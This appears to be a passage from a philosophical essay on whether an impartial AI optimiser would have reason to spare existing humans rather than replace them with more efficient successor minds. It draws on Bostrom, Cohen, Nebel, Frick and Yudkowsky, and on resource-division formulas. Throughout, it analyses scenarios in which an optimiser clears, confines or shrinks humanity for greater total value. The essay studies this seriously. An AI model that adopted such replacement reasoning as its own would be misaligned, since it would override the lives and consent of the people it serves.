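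These models treat 1,400 years as 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, and in a later model he gives extra years diminishing value, at a rate taken from health economics. That rate is enough to explain the refusal. But applying it to fixed spans of 40 and 1,400 years only lowers the break-even risk from 97 to about 93 per cent, because the longer life is so long that it remains far more valuable even after a steep discount.

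The result depends heavily on the model's exclusion of future generations. If everyone dies, the model counts the years that people now alive would lose, but not the lives of those who would have been born later. Bostrom's earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), showed that when those generations count too, even very long delays can be best if they lower the risk of extinction. The new paper deliberately adopts the person-affecting stance, sets aside such matters as the moral status of digital minds, and denies that its analysis alone supports any policy. When readers objected online, Bostrom said that he would not endorse the stance all things considered, but that it might be one component of a more plausible view.

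In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom finds the disclaimer inadequate and thinks authors are responsible for which calculations they publish first. His more substantial criticism is that the models measure people's well-being but mostly ignore what they want, and many people care about future generations. Haggstrom guesses that the average person, offered a thousand-year life in return for a risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030, would refuse even if the risk were 1 per cent. He cites no survey, but if he is roughly right, a person-affecting view that counted preferences would reach very different conclusions from one that counts years. He also objects that the paper never mentions consent, and would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone took such a risk.

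Bostrom suggests that some people's concern for others roughly cancels out, since grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake while grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. This covers only concern for relatives who are already alive. It leaves out other interests of people who exist now, such as the hope of having great-grandchildren or the wish for humanity to go on.

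Another criticism starts from a footnote that allows the risk to be read as the expected fraction of people who die. On that reading, an optimiser with ten humans could kill nine and give the survivor 1,400 years, for a total of 1,400 life-years, against 400 if it left all ten alone. Most people would call that a massacre, but the arithmetic gives it the same value as a gamble that exposes all ten to the same 90 per cent chance of death. The gamble is arguably worse, because if it fails nobody is left. He replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy goes up, and that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the outcomes matched. That seems right, but the difference concerns what one may do to people, and an agent that only promotes the welfare of existing people would not take it into account.

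### Whom the claim covers, and for how long

If the ten humans have a claim because they would lose their lives, so does everything else on the farmland that has a life to lose. A hen may have less at stake than a farmer because her future holds less for her, but not simply because she is a hen. An AI that exists now and can fare well or badly has the same kind of claim. Humans would therefore be wrong to clear a building of a hundred contented machines to make room for a thousand human babies, and defenders of the ten must accept this to pass the reversal test.

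Successors gain the same claim as soon as they exist. If a thousand of them and ten humans then need the same land, existence no longer favours either group. The humans might say that they were there first, which may well give them rights, but that is a different reason from existence and needs its own defence.

The protection ends when the individuals who have it die. It gives an optimiser reason to keep the ten alive and well for as long as that benefits them, perhaps for many centuries if it can cure ageing, but no reason to add an eleventh. If people had fewer children, so that each generation were half the size of the one before, eight billion people would dwindle to one in about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years. Nobody would have died early, and the children who were never conceived would have no complaint.

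Existing people have interests in what comes after them. Many want children, would be lonely in an emptying world, or would find their work pointless if nobody were going to continue it. A person-affecting view counts these interests, and they could justify keeping humanity going for a long time. But if people enjoyed the successors' company and gradually stopped minding that humanity was ending, this justification would disappear. Frick himself thinks there is a separate reason for humanity to survive, which does not come from any individual's claims.

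## Whether existing value, including the human species, should be kept

If humanity dwindled away because people had fewer and fewer children, no individual would have a complaint, yet many people would feel that something had gone badly wrong. Mogensen makes a related point about sudden extinction in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*. Billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly, so their deaths cannot be all that makes extinction terrible. Whether others survive them seems to matter.

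Perhaps humanity is a valuable thing that already exists, and agents have a reason to keep such things whether or not losing them would wrong anybody. Many people think this about cathedrals and old forests. This reason could restrain an optimiser even if every human had agreed to be replaced. It need not be specific to humans, since their successors would also become valuable existing things.

### Cohen's bias towards existing value

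G. A. Cohen, a Marxist philosopher at Oxford, developed this idea near the end of his life. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something more valuable could replace it. Cohen remained a socialist, and his conservatism concerns valuable things rather than party politics.

Cohen opposed the view that things matter only because of the value they contain. On that view, we should destroy a fine statue whenever its material would make a slightly better one. Cohen complained that this treats the statue as a mere "vessel of aesthetic value" (quoted in Nebel 2021, *Conservatisms about the Valuable*). The optimiser regards the ten humans on the farmland in much the same way.

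*Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) describes Cohen's distinction between two ways of caring about a thing beyond the amount of value in it. A thing has *particular value* if it is worth cherishing as the valuable thing it is. Michelangelo's *David* has this value for anyone, including people who have never seen it. A thing has *personal value* because of its relation to somebody. A bride may keep her wedding dress, even though she could buy a finer one, because she was married in it.

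Cohen thought humans had both particular and personal value. In his view, people have a reason to preserve human beings because they are valuable creatures of a certain sort, and a further reason because "they are us". An AI cannot give the second reason, so only particular value could give every agent that recognises it a reason to preserve humans.

Pugh and his co-authors also point out that a follower of Cohen can appeal to particular value without treating human nature as sacred. Treating it as sacred seems odd, because a blind evolutionary process produced it and could easily have produced something else. If evolution had produced different valuable creatures, there would have been the same reason to keep those, which a cosmopolitan can accept.

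Cohen did not think the bias towards existing value was absolute. He thought a large enough improvement could justify a replacement, though people should still lament what they had lost. This does little to protect the ten humans, because an optimiser can lament them and still replace them. He also said that justice always overrides the bias, but for other cases he did not say how large an improvement must be. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes him asking readers not to expect him to say how far "our practice should honour the truth I hope to expose".

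We can't tell whether the bias saves the ten humans without knowing how much better a replacement must be. Cohen refuses to replace a statue with one that is "merely somewhat better", but the successors offer a hundred times the value. Suppose the optimiser replaces an existing thing only if the replacement is more than 150 times as good. The humans then keep their land for now, but if the value of the best available design doubles every ten years, it passes the threshold after about six years. The same rule then protects the new successors for about 72 years, until a design is more than 150 times as good as theirs. A bias with a fixed threshold therefore slows replacement, perhaps greatly, but doesn't stop it.

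### Whether the bias is justified

Nebel agrees with Cohen that we should care about valuable things, not merely the value in them, but he doubts that this justifies a bias toward keeping the things that already exist. If a ten-dollar note blows out of your pocket just as you find another, you have lost nothing worth regretting, because money is only a means. Now suppose you own a dress that belonged to Princess Diana, which you value for its own sake, and you lose it in acquiring another of her dresses that is just as good. Nebel thinks it isn't obvious that you have more to regret than if both dresses were only means. You could accept the exchange without caring only about the total value of your wardrobe. So another premise is needed to show that caring about a valuable thing gives us reason to keep it rather than replace it with something equally good.

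There are also valuable things that nobody has a reason to keep. A sandcastle is worth having, but we would not preserve it for ever even if we could. A pleasant sensation is good in itself, but people rightly give it up for one that feels slightly better. If humans were like pleasant sensations, the optimiser would be right to replace them.

Nebel's own explanation is that some things have a good of their own and are worth caring about for their own sake. We have reason to preserve them when continuing to exist is good *for them*. A pleasure has no good of its own, since it is good only for the person who feels it. The ten humans each have a good of their own, and their deaths would be bad for them, while the successors would lose nothing by never existing. For individual people, this explanation is close to the previous section's discussion of the claims of existing beings. It goes further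 only if sculptures, friendships or species also have a good of their own. Nebel is inclined to think that many things besides people do.

Samuel Scheffler argues that the reason to preserve existing things comes from valuing them. Valuing something partly means seeing oneself as having reasons to preserve it, and people can only value what they are acquainted with, which rules out replacements that do not exist yet. This seems to fit how people treat their friends and their old books. But as Nebel notes, Scheffler does not think anyone is obliged to value every valuable thing, so an optimiser that had never come to value humans would have no reason of this kind to spare them. Nebel replies that he has a reason to preserve other people's children even though he doesn't value them himself. A clause meant to bind a powerful agent that may not value humans needs a reason like that.

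*Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley, 2024) offers a more modest account, in which people become attached to things that are part of their lives and severing the attachment hurts. That hurt is a real harm, but the optimiser already counts it as lost joy and can make up for it with new joy elsewhere. And if only humans are attached to humanity, no one will be left to grieve once humans are gone.

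Some of the bias may really be a response to history. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) argues that someone who ranks actions by their results can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as a source of value. In a supporting example from Pugh and his co-authors, Michelangelo carves a magnificent *Eve*, then immediately realises he could use the same stone for something even better. Destroying the new *Eve* seems much less objectionable than destroying *David*, which people have admired for centuries, although both exist and are beautiful.

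If history is one more value to add up, the optimiser can include it as h, the yearly value of the humans' history. The ten then keep their land if and only if h is greater than 594a + 396b. But most of that history belongs to humanity as a whole rather than to these ten, and the optimiser might secure nearly all of it by keeping ten other people where doing so would sacrifice less value. Cohen's version is less open to this objection, because Cohen denies that enough other goods can always make up for the loss of the thing itself.

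### Nostalgia and the full universe

Philip Sutton, who reviewed a draft of Goertzel's 2004 essay, proposed the value of nostalgia, meaning the preservation of what already exists. Goertzel admitted that he had left it out because he didn't much care about it. He thought he should be free to keep the existing things he was attached to, such as his family, his pets and his Jimi Hendrix CDs, but he saw no intrinsic value in maintaining the past. That leaves only the value of choice to protect existing things, and weighing the choices involved did not favour the ten humans.

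Goertzel didn't think Nostalgia conflicted with his other values. The universe is big enough that an agent could probably preserve the most important existing patterns and use the rest of it for new ones. Growth and Nostalgia would conflict only in a "full" universe, where every piece of mass-energy belongs to a pattern that some sentient being treasures. In that case he would side with growth, though he wasn't sure the universe would ever be full.

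But a maximiser of growth conflicts with Nostalgia much sooner. It will use the farmland once it has used all the other matter within reach, whether or not anyone treasures that other matter. It may even use the farmland first if that is the nearest and easiest site to use. The size of the universe protects old things only if new matter keeps coming within reach quickly enough, or if the agent gives old things some weight of their own. Goertzel declined to make that weight a basic value.

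*Joy, Growth and Choice* defines growth as requiring some continuity with old patterns, which may restore some protection for existing value. If an optimiser scraped the farmland bare and started up a thousand unrelated minds, some of its 400 units of growth would not count, because they would be novelty without that continuity.

But a pattern can continue after its bearers are gone. Italian grew out of Latin and went beyond it, and no community now speaks Latin as its mother tongue. Successors who had learned from human books, or whose designers had copied parts of the human brain, could continue humanity in the same way. So Goertzel's account of growth gives an optimiser a reason to learn a great deal from the ten humans before it replaces them, but that reason lasts only until it has finished learning.

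### From living humans to humanity

Cohen defends a bias toward conserving existing value. Pugh and his co-authors raise the difficulty that none of the people who will live in the year 2500 exist yet, so there is nothing of theirs to conserve. Unless humanity is itself an existing thing, the bias covers only the particular humans who exist now.

Cohen's favourite example, All Souls College in Oxford, suggests how humanity could be an existing thing of value. All Souls has lasted for centuries, though all its early fellows are dead. Someone who wants to keep the college therefore has a reason to want new fellows, even if no candidate has a claim to be elected. In the same way, people who value humanity have a reason to want children born, though no possible child has a claim to be born. In *‘Humanity’*, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns observes that most people seem to think of humanity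 as something like a corporate entity, not simply as all living humans.

In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) argues that humanity should continue because it has *final value*, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, as great works of art and wonders of nature are. The fitting response is to sustain it. He cannot appeal to all the happy lives to come, because he thinks our reasons to make people happy are conditional on their existing. His argument supports having enough people to keep humanity going, but it gives no reason to prefer eighty billion people to eight billion.

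It is less clear that Frick's argument favours humans over their possible successors. Successors could have all the things that make humanity remarkable, including language, science, art and the ability to act on moral reasons, and they would then have final value too. Frick can still say that humanity is already here and that sustaining a valuable thing is different from building another of equal value. But he leaves open what the survival of humanity consists in, and an optimiser would ask whether a civilisation of machines that carried on human science and literature was humanity in a new form. Salon (2023), in an opinion piece, distinguishes *terminal extinction*, in which our species disappears for ever, from *final extinction*, in which it also leaves no successors. A human clause has to prevent terminal extinction, but many reasons for dreading the end of humanity apply only to final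 extinction.

Scheffler's best-known argument seems to be one of them. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine that they will live out their natural lives but the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. In another version, everyone becomes infertile and the last generation grows old. Scheffler expects that people would lose much of their confidence in what they were doing. A researcher might see little point in seeking a cancer cure that would take fifty years to find, and even writing a novel might seem hollow. He concludes that the value people find in their lives depends heavily on the existence of later generations, whom they will never meet.

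This shows that people now alive have a stake in what comes later, which is a strong reason to make sure that someone succeeds them. How far they need those successors to be human varies. The cancer researcher needs humans, since machines do not get cancer, but the novelist might be content with artificial readers who understood her book. According to the University of Oxford's *2015 Uehiro Lectures* (2015), Scheffler also traces the concern for successors to a conservative disposition to sustain what we already value. On that account, whether successors must be human depends largely on what people value. Someone who loves mathematics could entrust it to machines, but someone who loves her village's way of life probably could not.

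In *On becoming extinct*, Lenman (2002) doubts that the timing of humanity's inevitable extinction matters from an impersonal point of view. He finds it reasonable for people to want successors who will think about them and their work, much as they want children, but he regards this as a local and personal concern. If he is right, an impartial agent has no reason to prefer that humanity last a million years rather than a thousand.

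A defender of conservation can accept some of this. We don't think it's acceptable to smash a statue today because it will eventually crumble, and our reason for leaving it alone doesn't seem to depend on how many years it has left. But Lenman's doubt still counts against the claim that humanity should last *as long as possible*. The bias towards existing value gives an agent a reason not to destroy humanity, but much less guidance on how hard to work to prolong it.

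Finneron-Burns reaches a related conclusion from contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. Only someone with a personal stake can reject a principle. In *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), she considers four reasons for thinking extinction wrong. The people it prevents from being born cannot object, because they never exist. The loss of civilisation and rational life is not in itself a loss to any particular person. Only the other two reasons count, which are the suffering and early deaths of existing people and their distress at the prospect of extinction. On this view, extinction would wrong no one if it came about by general agreement and without distress.

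She and Frick need not disagree about that. Scanlon meant his theory to cover what people owe to one another, and he accepted that there are other reasons, such as reasons not to destroy a canyon. Frick's reason could be one of these. But the kind of reason it is affects how strongly it can bind anyone. People may force one another to respect rights, but are usually more hesitant to force one another to have children for the sake of something valuable.

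### Whether anyone may be made to stay human

Human Preservationism would force people to stay human even if all of them wished to become something else. Of all the grounds for a human clause, preserving existing value supports this view most, because the others tend to no longer apply once everyone has freely agreed to stop being human.

Even so, Cohen's bias falls well short of justifying the rule. It is not absolute, and he would have put justice before it. Suppose that all eight billion people want to leave humanity behind, and that a population of ten thousand is enough to keep the species going. Enforcing the rule would then mean holding one person in every 800,000 against their will, perhaps chosen by lottery, and doing the same to some of their descendants in every later generation. These people could obviously complain of injustice. Unlike paintings in a museum, people can object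 to being kept, and if part of what makes humanity worth keeping is that its members reason and choose, holding them captive damages what the rule is meant to save.

The rule also looks strange when applied to *Homo erectus*, an earlier human species. If *Homo erectus* could have redesigned its children as modern humans, a powerful guardian following the rule would have forbidden it, because *Homo erectus* was a valuable existing species. Few of us would think the guardian was right, however valuable the species was. Someone who would overrule that guardian but appoint one to protect modern humans prefers our own species.

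Human Preservationism also has an internal tension. Pugh and his co-authors cite an argument by Savulescu and the philosopher Ingmar Persson that people may need to improve their moral dispositions biologically, because small groups will increasingly be able to destroy everyone. If the human race can survive only that way, a guardian has to choose between preserving the race and preserving its present nature. Cohen allowed for some change. He wanted All Souls to remain *what* it is, but not necessarily exactly *as* it is, and the college has installed plumbing and electricity without ceasing to be All Souls. He was warier of changing people. He found the idea of a man gradually replacing his own flesh and brain tissue with perfect artificial parts "ghastly", and would not have wanted genetic engineering to eliminate all our bad features, perhaps not even envy. But a reason to regret such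 changes does not establish a right to prevent them.

A weaker policy seems defensible. An agent that valued humanity could make human life easy and attractive for anyone who wanted it, and accept the result if nobody did. Governments treat threatened languages similarly when they pay for schools that teach in them but do not forbid parents to speak another language at home.

### Bias towards the way things are

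A critic may suspect that people simply like whatever they are used to. Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord devised a way of checking for this in *The Reversal Test* (2006). If someone thinks that raising a quantity would be bad, ask whether lowering it would be good. If they object to both, they are claiming that the present level happens to be about the best there is, and they should explain why. Otherwise, status quo bias is the likely explanation. (The test that imagines humans as the newcomers is a different one, aimed at partiality towards a species.)

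Bostrom and Ord add a second step. In their example, a poison in the water supply will slightly damage everyone's brain, so people take a gene therapy that raises their intelligence just enough to compensate. Years later the poison disappears, and people will become cleverer than they ever were unless they reverse the therapy. Hardly anyone would reverse it. Someone who originally objected to raising intelligence, but would let it rise now, probably had no good reason to object.

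This damages the case of anyone who says that humans have just the right amount of intelligence or just the right lifespan. It does less damage to Cohen, who grants that the replacement may be better but says that we have a reason to keep the original anyway. By the same reasoning, if the thousand successors already lived on the farmland, he would have a reason to leave them there, even if someone had a good plan for bringing back ten humans.

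That last verdict will disappoint many defenders of humanity, and Nebel thinks it is a flaw. He imagines that All Souls becomes a Christian rock label that hosts children's birthday parties, and that the fellows can undo the change the next day. Surely they should. But a bias towards whatever valuable thing exists favours keeping the rock label and gives no reason to restore the old college. Likewise, if an optimiser wrongly replaced humanity overnight but could still bring it back, this bias would give it a reason not to. Nebel's own version can support restoring a lost thing, provided that thing would benefit from existing again, though he thinks the replacement may by then have some claim as well.

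Cohen's bias applies only to existing things that have value, so it gives no reason to preserve smallpox. Nebel points out that things can go well or badly for the Nazi Party too, and that this gives nobody a reason to preserve it. Humanity is a harder case because it has both good and bad in it. Humans kill tens of billions of land animals a year for food, most of which have short, unpleasant lives. If justice extends to animals and always overrides the bias, a powerful agent may have to end the slaughter. But it can do that by changing what people eat, so the slaughter is a weak reason for removing humans.

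### How much of humanity would have to remain

An optimiser that accepted a duty to keep humanity would look for the way to comply that sacrificed the least value. If each person used as much land as now, ten thousand people would need about 1/800,000 of the land that eight billion use. Since successors get a hundred times as much value from the same area, a reserve of that size would lower the total value by roughly 0.0001 per cent. Keeping only frozen embryos, or a complete digital record of human genes and literature, would sacrifice even less.

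Keeping a record of something probably isn't enough to preserve its particular value, because that value belongs to the thing itself. Photographs of *David* don't make it acceptable to grind up the marble, and recordings of a language don't keep it alive once nobody speaks it. Frozen embryos could in principle bring the human species back, but if humanity existed only as embryos, it would have stopped doing almost everything that made Frick and others think it worth sustaining.

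Whether keeping ten thousand people alive would preserve humanity depends on what humanity is. If it is a biological species, ten thousand would be enough, and an optimising agent could let the rest of us die out. But All Souls, an Oxford college, would hardly survive if someone demolished it and kept two of its fellows in a comfortable house. Humanity might also include its cities, its quarrels, its thousands of languages, and humans' control over most of their own affairs. People in a reserve would lose that control if their keepers made every important decision, even if every human gene were preserved. Keeping humanity in this fuller sense would take far more land and power than the agent would like to give up, and it still wouldn't guarantee a place to any particular person now alive.

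## Whether having several values leaves room for humans

Cohen's bias protects humanity because humanity already exists. A cosmopolitan might also argue that there are several kinds of good, that humans realise some of them in their own way, and that a universe with only the most efficient minds would be poorer. Thomas Aquinas argued similarly that although an angel is better than a stone, it doesn't follow that two angels are better than an angel and a stone.

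*Value pluralism* is the view that there are several basic values, none reducible to the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) distinguishes it from the weaker claim that many different things can be good, which almost everyone accepts. A hedonist, for example, can value music and friendship while holding that they are good only because they give pleasure.

Having several basic values does not by itself help the humans on the farmland. Goertzel has three, but an agent that adds up weighted values still maximises a single number, and the successors score higher than the humans on all three.

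Recognizing several values may only give the successors more ways to surpass humans. Shulman and Bostrom consider the goods that philosophers often list alongside pleasure, such as friendship, achievement and moral virtue. If friendship consists of loyalty, mutual understanding and a shared history, digital minds could have more friends than humans do, and keep them far longer. A digital mind could also begin life with extensive moral knowledge and, unlike any human adult, never do anything wrong.

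Having several values can help existing humans only if the values combine in some way other than a weighted sum. Each addition to a value might count for less the more of it there already is, some outcomes might be impossible to rank against each other, or enough of one value might outrank any amount of another.

### Dividing the resources

Let R be the total resources and h the amount that goes to humans. Suppose each unit yields value a when humans use it and b when successors do, with a smaller than b. The total is

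a·h + b·(R − h).

As on the farmland, this is highest when humans get nothing.

Now suppose that both the human good and the successors' good have *diminishing returns*, so that an extra unit adds less value the more there already is. A common way to model this is with a logarithm, where every doubling adds the same amount of value. The agent then maximises

a·ln h + b·ln(R − h).

Giving humans a little more adds value at the rate a/h and costs value at the rate b/(R − h). When h is close to zero, a/h is enormous, so the agent always leaves humans something. The two rates are equal when a(R − h) = bh, which gives

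h = aR/(a + b).

If b is a million times a, humans get about a millionth of everything.

That could be plenty. The Sun puts out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and a millionth of this is roughly two thousand times the sunlight that reaches the Earth and nearly twenty million times the power people use today. But if R is only the ten humans' ten-hectare farm, a millionth of it is a tenth of a square metre, which is too little to feed them. The formula also leaves open which resources humans get. A millionth of the solar system's mass is about a third of the Earth's, so an agent that divided resources by mass might not let humans keep the planet.

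With logarithms, humans' share doesn't shrink as successors become more efficient. If successors got a thousand times as much from each unit, the second term would become b·ln(1,000(R − h)), which is the old term plus a constant, so the best h would stay the same. With other curves, such as square roots, humans' share can shrink. If the agent maximises √h + √(k(R − h)), where k is the successors' advantage in efficiency, the best h is R/(1 + k). Humans then get about 1 per cent of R when k is 100 and about 0.1 per cent when k is 1,000.

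Diminishing returns on the human side alone do not give humans a share that grows with R. If the successors' good keeps adding up in full, the agent maximises a·ln h + b·(R − h), and the best h is a/b (provided R is at least that large). When b is a million times a, humans get a millionth of one unit, even if R is a galaxy. A utilitarian who thinks the billionth happy life adds as much as the first will insist on this formula. To secure a growing share for humans, a pluralist has to deny that the value of successors' lives simply adds up.

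### Giving human goods their own term

The logarithms protected humans only because the human good had a term of its own. Suppose instead that an optimiser takes the logarithms of Goertzel's three totals and maximises a·ln H + b·ln G + c·ln C. If humans keep a share x of the farmland, the totals are:

- joy: 6x + 600(1 − x)
- growth: 4x + 400(1 − x)
- choice: 10x + 990(1 − x)

All three fall as x rises, so their logarithms fall too, and the best x is zero. Diminishing returns to joy in general give the optimiser no reason to favour one being's joy over another's.

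In calculations like this, humans can keep a share only if they produce more of at least one good per unit of resources than successors do. Perhaps courage is one such good, since it takes some courage to risk a life you can lose. But the optimiser could build successors who can die, and run a hundred of them on the resources one human needs. Humans' share is safe from more efficient successors only if the calculation counts something nobody else can supply, such as the continuation of human history by human beings.

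Group prioritarianism is an alternative that needs no distinctively human good. It counts only welfare, but values each group's welfare separately and with diminishing returns, so one more happy life matters less in a group that already has trillions. Humans then keep a share because they are a separate group with much less total welfare. The difficulty is showing that they are a separate group in the relevant sense.

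The compromise Shulman and Bostrom recommend also depends on diminishing returns. They suggest giving 99.99 per cent of resources to digital super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. A total utilitarian would find this about 99.99 per cent as good as giving the digital minds everything. Humans might find it more than 90 per cent as good as having everything themselves, because an economy of digital minds would be so rich that even a tiny share would exceed everything people own now.

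This is an attractive bargain between two parties, but an optimiser maximising only total welfare would still take the last 0.01 per cent if it could. Shulman and Bostrom also ask whether humans could justify keeping their share once the digital minds exist. If there were a trillion digital minds for every human, each human would have about a hundred million times as much as the average digital mind, and few people would accept that arrangement if it benefited an aristocratic family. They suggest testing the bargain by asking whether we would endorse it among non-digital minds in a similar position. To keep it stable, they consider creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold it, which would mean creating voters for their views.

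### Outcomes that have no ranking

Isaiah Berlin, who did most to make pluralism well known, would have objected to the weighted sum itself. In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, he argued that people's ultimate ends conflict and no single formula can harmonise them, so people must choose between them and lose something whichever they choose. He thought this was why freedom to choose matters so much. His argument favours leaving room for many ways of life, and both humans and successors could appeal to it.

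If no formula covers every conflict, two outcomes may be *incomparable*, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. But if they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and it doesn't seem to be.

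The same reasoning can apply to the farmland. Someone may be unable to call a thousand successors either better or worse than ten humans. If the two outcomes were equally good, a thousand and one successors would be better than the ten humans. If it still seems wrong to call them better, the original outcomes are incomparable.

When neither outcome ranks above the other, the optimiser may either spare the humans or replace them, because neither choice has a better alternative. Hsieh (2007), in *Is incomparability a problem for anyone?*, argues that a choice between incomparable alternatives can still be justified, so the agent need not be irrational whichever it picks. A human clause could decide the choice, as it could for Broome's unranked outcomes, but so could a clause favouring successors.

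The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that Raz's two careers can be compared after all. In her view, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, but they weren't equally creative either. She says they are *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. On Wlodek Rabinowicz's account, two things are on a par when it is reasonable to prefer either one, so the optimiser may still choose either.

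But the permission that parity gives may last only until somebody can build clearly better successors. Chang points out that Mozart was clearly more creative than a bad sculptor, even though he and Michelangelo are on a par. So one option can be on a par with some rivals and clearly better or worse than others. A thousand successors may be on a par with ten humans, while a billion wiser and happier ones may be clearly better.

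An agent that uses its permission carelessly can also make things worse. It might replace ten humans with welfare 8 each with a thousand successors, and later replace the successors with ten other humans with welfare 5 each. Each step could be permissible, yet the result is plainly worse than the start. The agent could avoid this by sticking to a policy. Always sparing humans would work, but so would a rule against replacing anyone without a clear improvement, and that rule doesn't single out humans.

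Some philosophers deny that incomparability exists. If options seem incomparable only because we don't know enough about them, a superintelligent optimiser might work out how they rank, and the ranking could go against us. James Griffin and John Broome think that "better" is a vague word, like "bald", and that in some cases there is no definite answer about which option is better. The optimiser would then lack clear instructions, which is not quite the same as being permitted to choose either option.

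### Thresholds between values

Pluralists who want to require the optimiser to spare humans can appeal to a threshold. Griffin describes a *discontinuity* between two values, where enough of one outranks any amount of the other. If one flourishing human community outranked any amount of joy among successors, the optimiser would have to keep a human community.

It is hard to explain why the threshold would favour humans. John Stuart Mill thought it better to be a dissatisfied human being than a satisfied pig, because humans are capable of higher pleasures. Griffin similarly says that we rank a certain amount of life at a very high level above any amount at a very low level. Successors whose ordinary thoughts are beyond any human could say the same about us. Enough of their lives might then outrank any number of ours, which would leave humans worse off than if we simply added up the value of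 all lives.

Even if a threshold favours humans, the optimiser may stop giving them resources once they reach it. Suppose a community counts as flourishing once it has m units of resources, and its value depends only on whether it reaches that threshold. The optimiser will then give humans exactly m units.

### Complex and fragile value

In discussions of AI, Yudkowsky made the best-known claim that value has many parts. Arbital's *Complexity of value* explains it with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things worth wanting for their own sake, such as health, knowledge, beauty, friendship and freedom. Yudkowsky claims that a page of computer code could not capture this list.

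In his January 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky added that losing just one part of human values can sometimes ruin everything. He imagined a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. It finds the best experience it can and replays it until the end of time. Another mind enjoys the feeling of making discoveries but doesn't care whether it discovers anything. A third makes real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them, though he wasn't sure this was possible.

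One way to model his idea is to multiply the parts of value instead of adding them. If a future's value is its joy *times* its novelty, a future without novelty is worth nothing, however much joy it has. This is closely related to the resource calculation, because maximising the product hᵃ(R − h)ᵇ is the same as maximising a·ln h + b·ln(R − h). So someone who thinks value is fragile in this way, and who counts human lives among the things to multiply, has accepted the assumption that gave humans their millionth.

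Yudkowsky's examples of what a good future needs include sentient beings, enjoyment, variety, discovery and free choice, but he does not say that it needs humans. He writes that he would be happy with a galactic civilisation of strange beings whose pleasures he could not begin to understand, and that this is what the future looks like if things go right. He wants to preserve "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals", where metamorals are roughly the standards people use to revise their morals. Machines that hated monotony, loved one another and made real discoveries could carry on that inheritance after the last human had died.

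His thesis therefore supports keeping many values that came from humans, which is different from keeping humans. Keeping those values could still save us, because they include objections to killing people who want to live, and an AI that had inherited them in detail would not clear the farmland. But it is those particular objections that would protect the ten humans, while the complexity of value only explains why it would be dangerous to leave anything out.

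It also explains why Goertzel's short list might fail. Adding growth to happiness rules out a future like that of the mind that never gets bored, but Yudkowsky would expect the list to still lack something just as important. He also warns that short English words such as "learning" and "choosing" hide a lot of detail.

Setting a very high standard for the future can also put existing humans at risk. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* considers the view that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best possible one, which it calls eutopia. On its scale, extinction is worth 0 and eutopia is worth 1, so a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of eutopia and a 40 per cent chance of extinction is worth 0.6, more than a guaranteed future worth 0.5. If that view is right, many futures that look wonderful to us may score below 0.6, and an agent that promoted value on this scale would risk everybody's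 life on the gamble rather than accept one of them.

### Variety without humans

A pluralist might value variety itself, and Goertzel's growth term is already close to this. Humans differ from the successors, so losing them would make the universe less varied.

But new kinds of beings could add more variety than humans do. Shulman and Bostrom expect some digital minds to differ from one another more than a human mind differs from a cat's. Suppose resources R are split equally among N equally efficient kinds of being, and the value of each kind is the square root of its share. The total value is N√(R/N), or √(NR), which rises whenever the optimiser adds another kind. It will therefore keep inventing kinds, and the humans' share will keep shrinking. Once each share is barely enough for a kind to survive, the optimiser can fit in more kinds by dropping those that need the most resources. Humans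 need a hundred times as much as a successor, so they would be among the first dropped.

Or the optimiser might keep only a small sample of humans, such as the reserve of ten thousand people. People are much alike, so each additional person adds less variety than the last. If human variety grew with the logarithm of the population, the reserve would supply about 40 per cent of the variety of eight billion people. These diminishing returns give the optimiser a reason to keep some humans, but they also mean that it gives up little variety for each person it does without.

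Someone who wants to secure more for humans can give human goods a separate term with a large weight, but this may just be the human clause in mathematical form. Anyone who chooses the weights so that humans survive has already assumed that they should. Pluralism itself doesn't set the weights. The calculation that gave humans a millionth of R assumed that b was a million times a. If b were a thousand trillion times a, humanity's share of the Sun's output would be about 48 watts per person, roughly half of what a resting human body uses.

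A term for human goods also fails the naming test. A defender can avoid naming humans by giving every distinct kind of being its own term, but she then has to say what makes a kind distinct. If humans and successors count as one kind, the successors take everything. She could treat groups as distinct when the difference between them explains a large gap in how well they fare. This would separate humans from successors, but it would also separate chickens from humans, so anyone who uses it to claim a share for humanity owes chickens a much better share of the Earth today.

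Treating each individual as a separate kind doesn't save the ten humans either. Suppose the thousand successors already exist and share the farmland with them. If every individual has an equally weighted logarithmic term, the best division gives each of them 1/1,010 of the land. That is nearly enough for a successor, but a human needs a tenth of the land, so she gets about 1 per cent of what she needs.

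If humans and successors each have one term as a group, with equal weights, the humans get half the land, which can feed five of them. The group term doesn't determine which five, and they need not include any of the original ten, because five new humans who lived equally well would contribute just as much to it. As long as the optimiser keeps that term, there may be humans on the farmland indefinitely, but no particular person can count on being one of them.

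## Rules an impartial agent would have reason to adopt toward weaker beings

A hospital whose only aim is to heal as many patients as possible may still forbid its surgeons to operate on their own children, because surgeons who follow this rule make fewer mistakes. A rule has an *indirect justification* of this kind if the agent's basic values don't contain it, but the agent serves those values better by following it than by judging each case separately.

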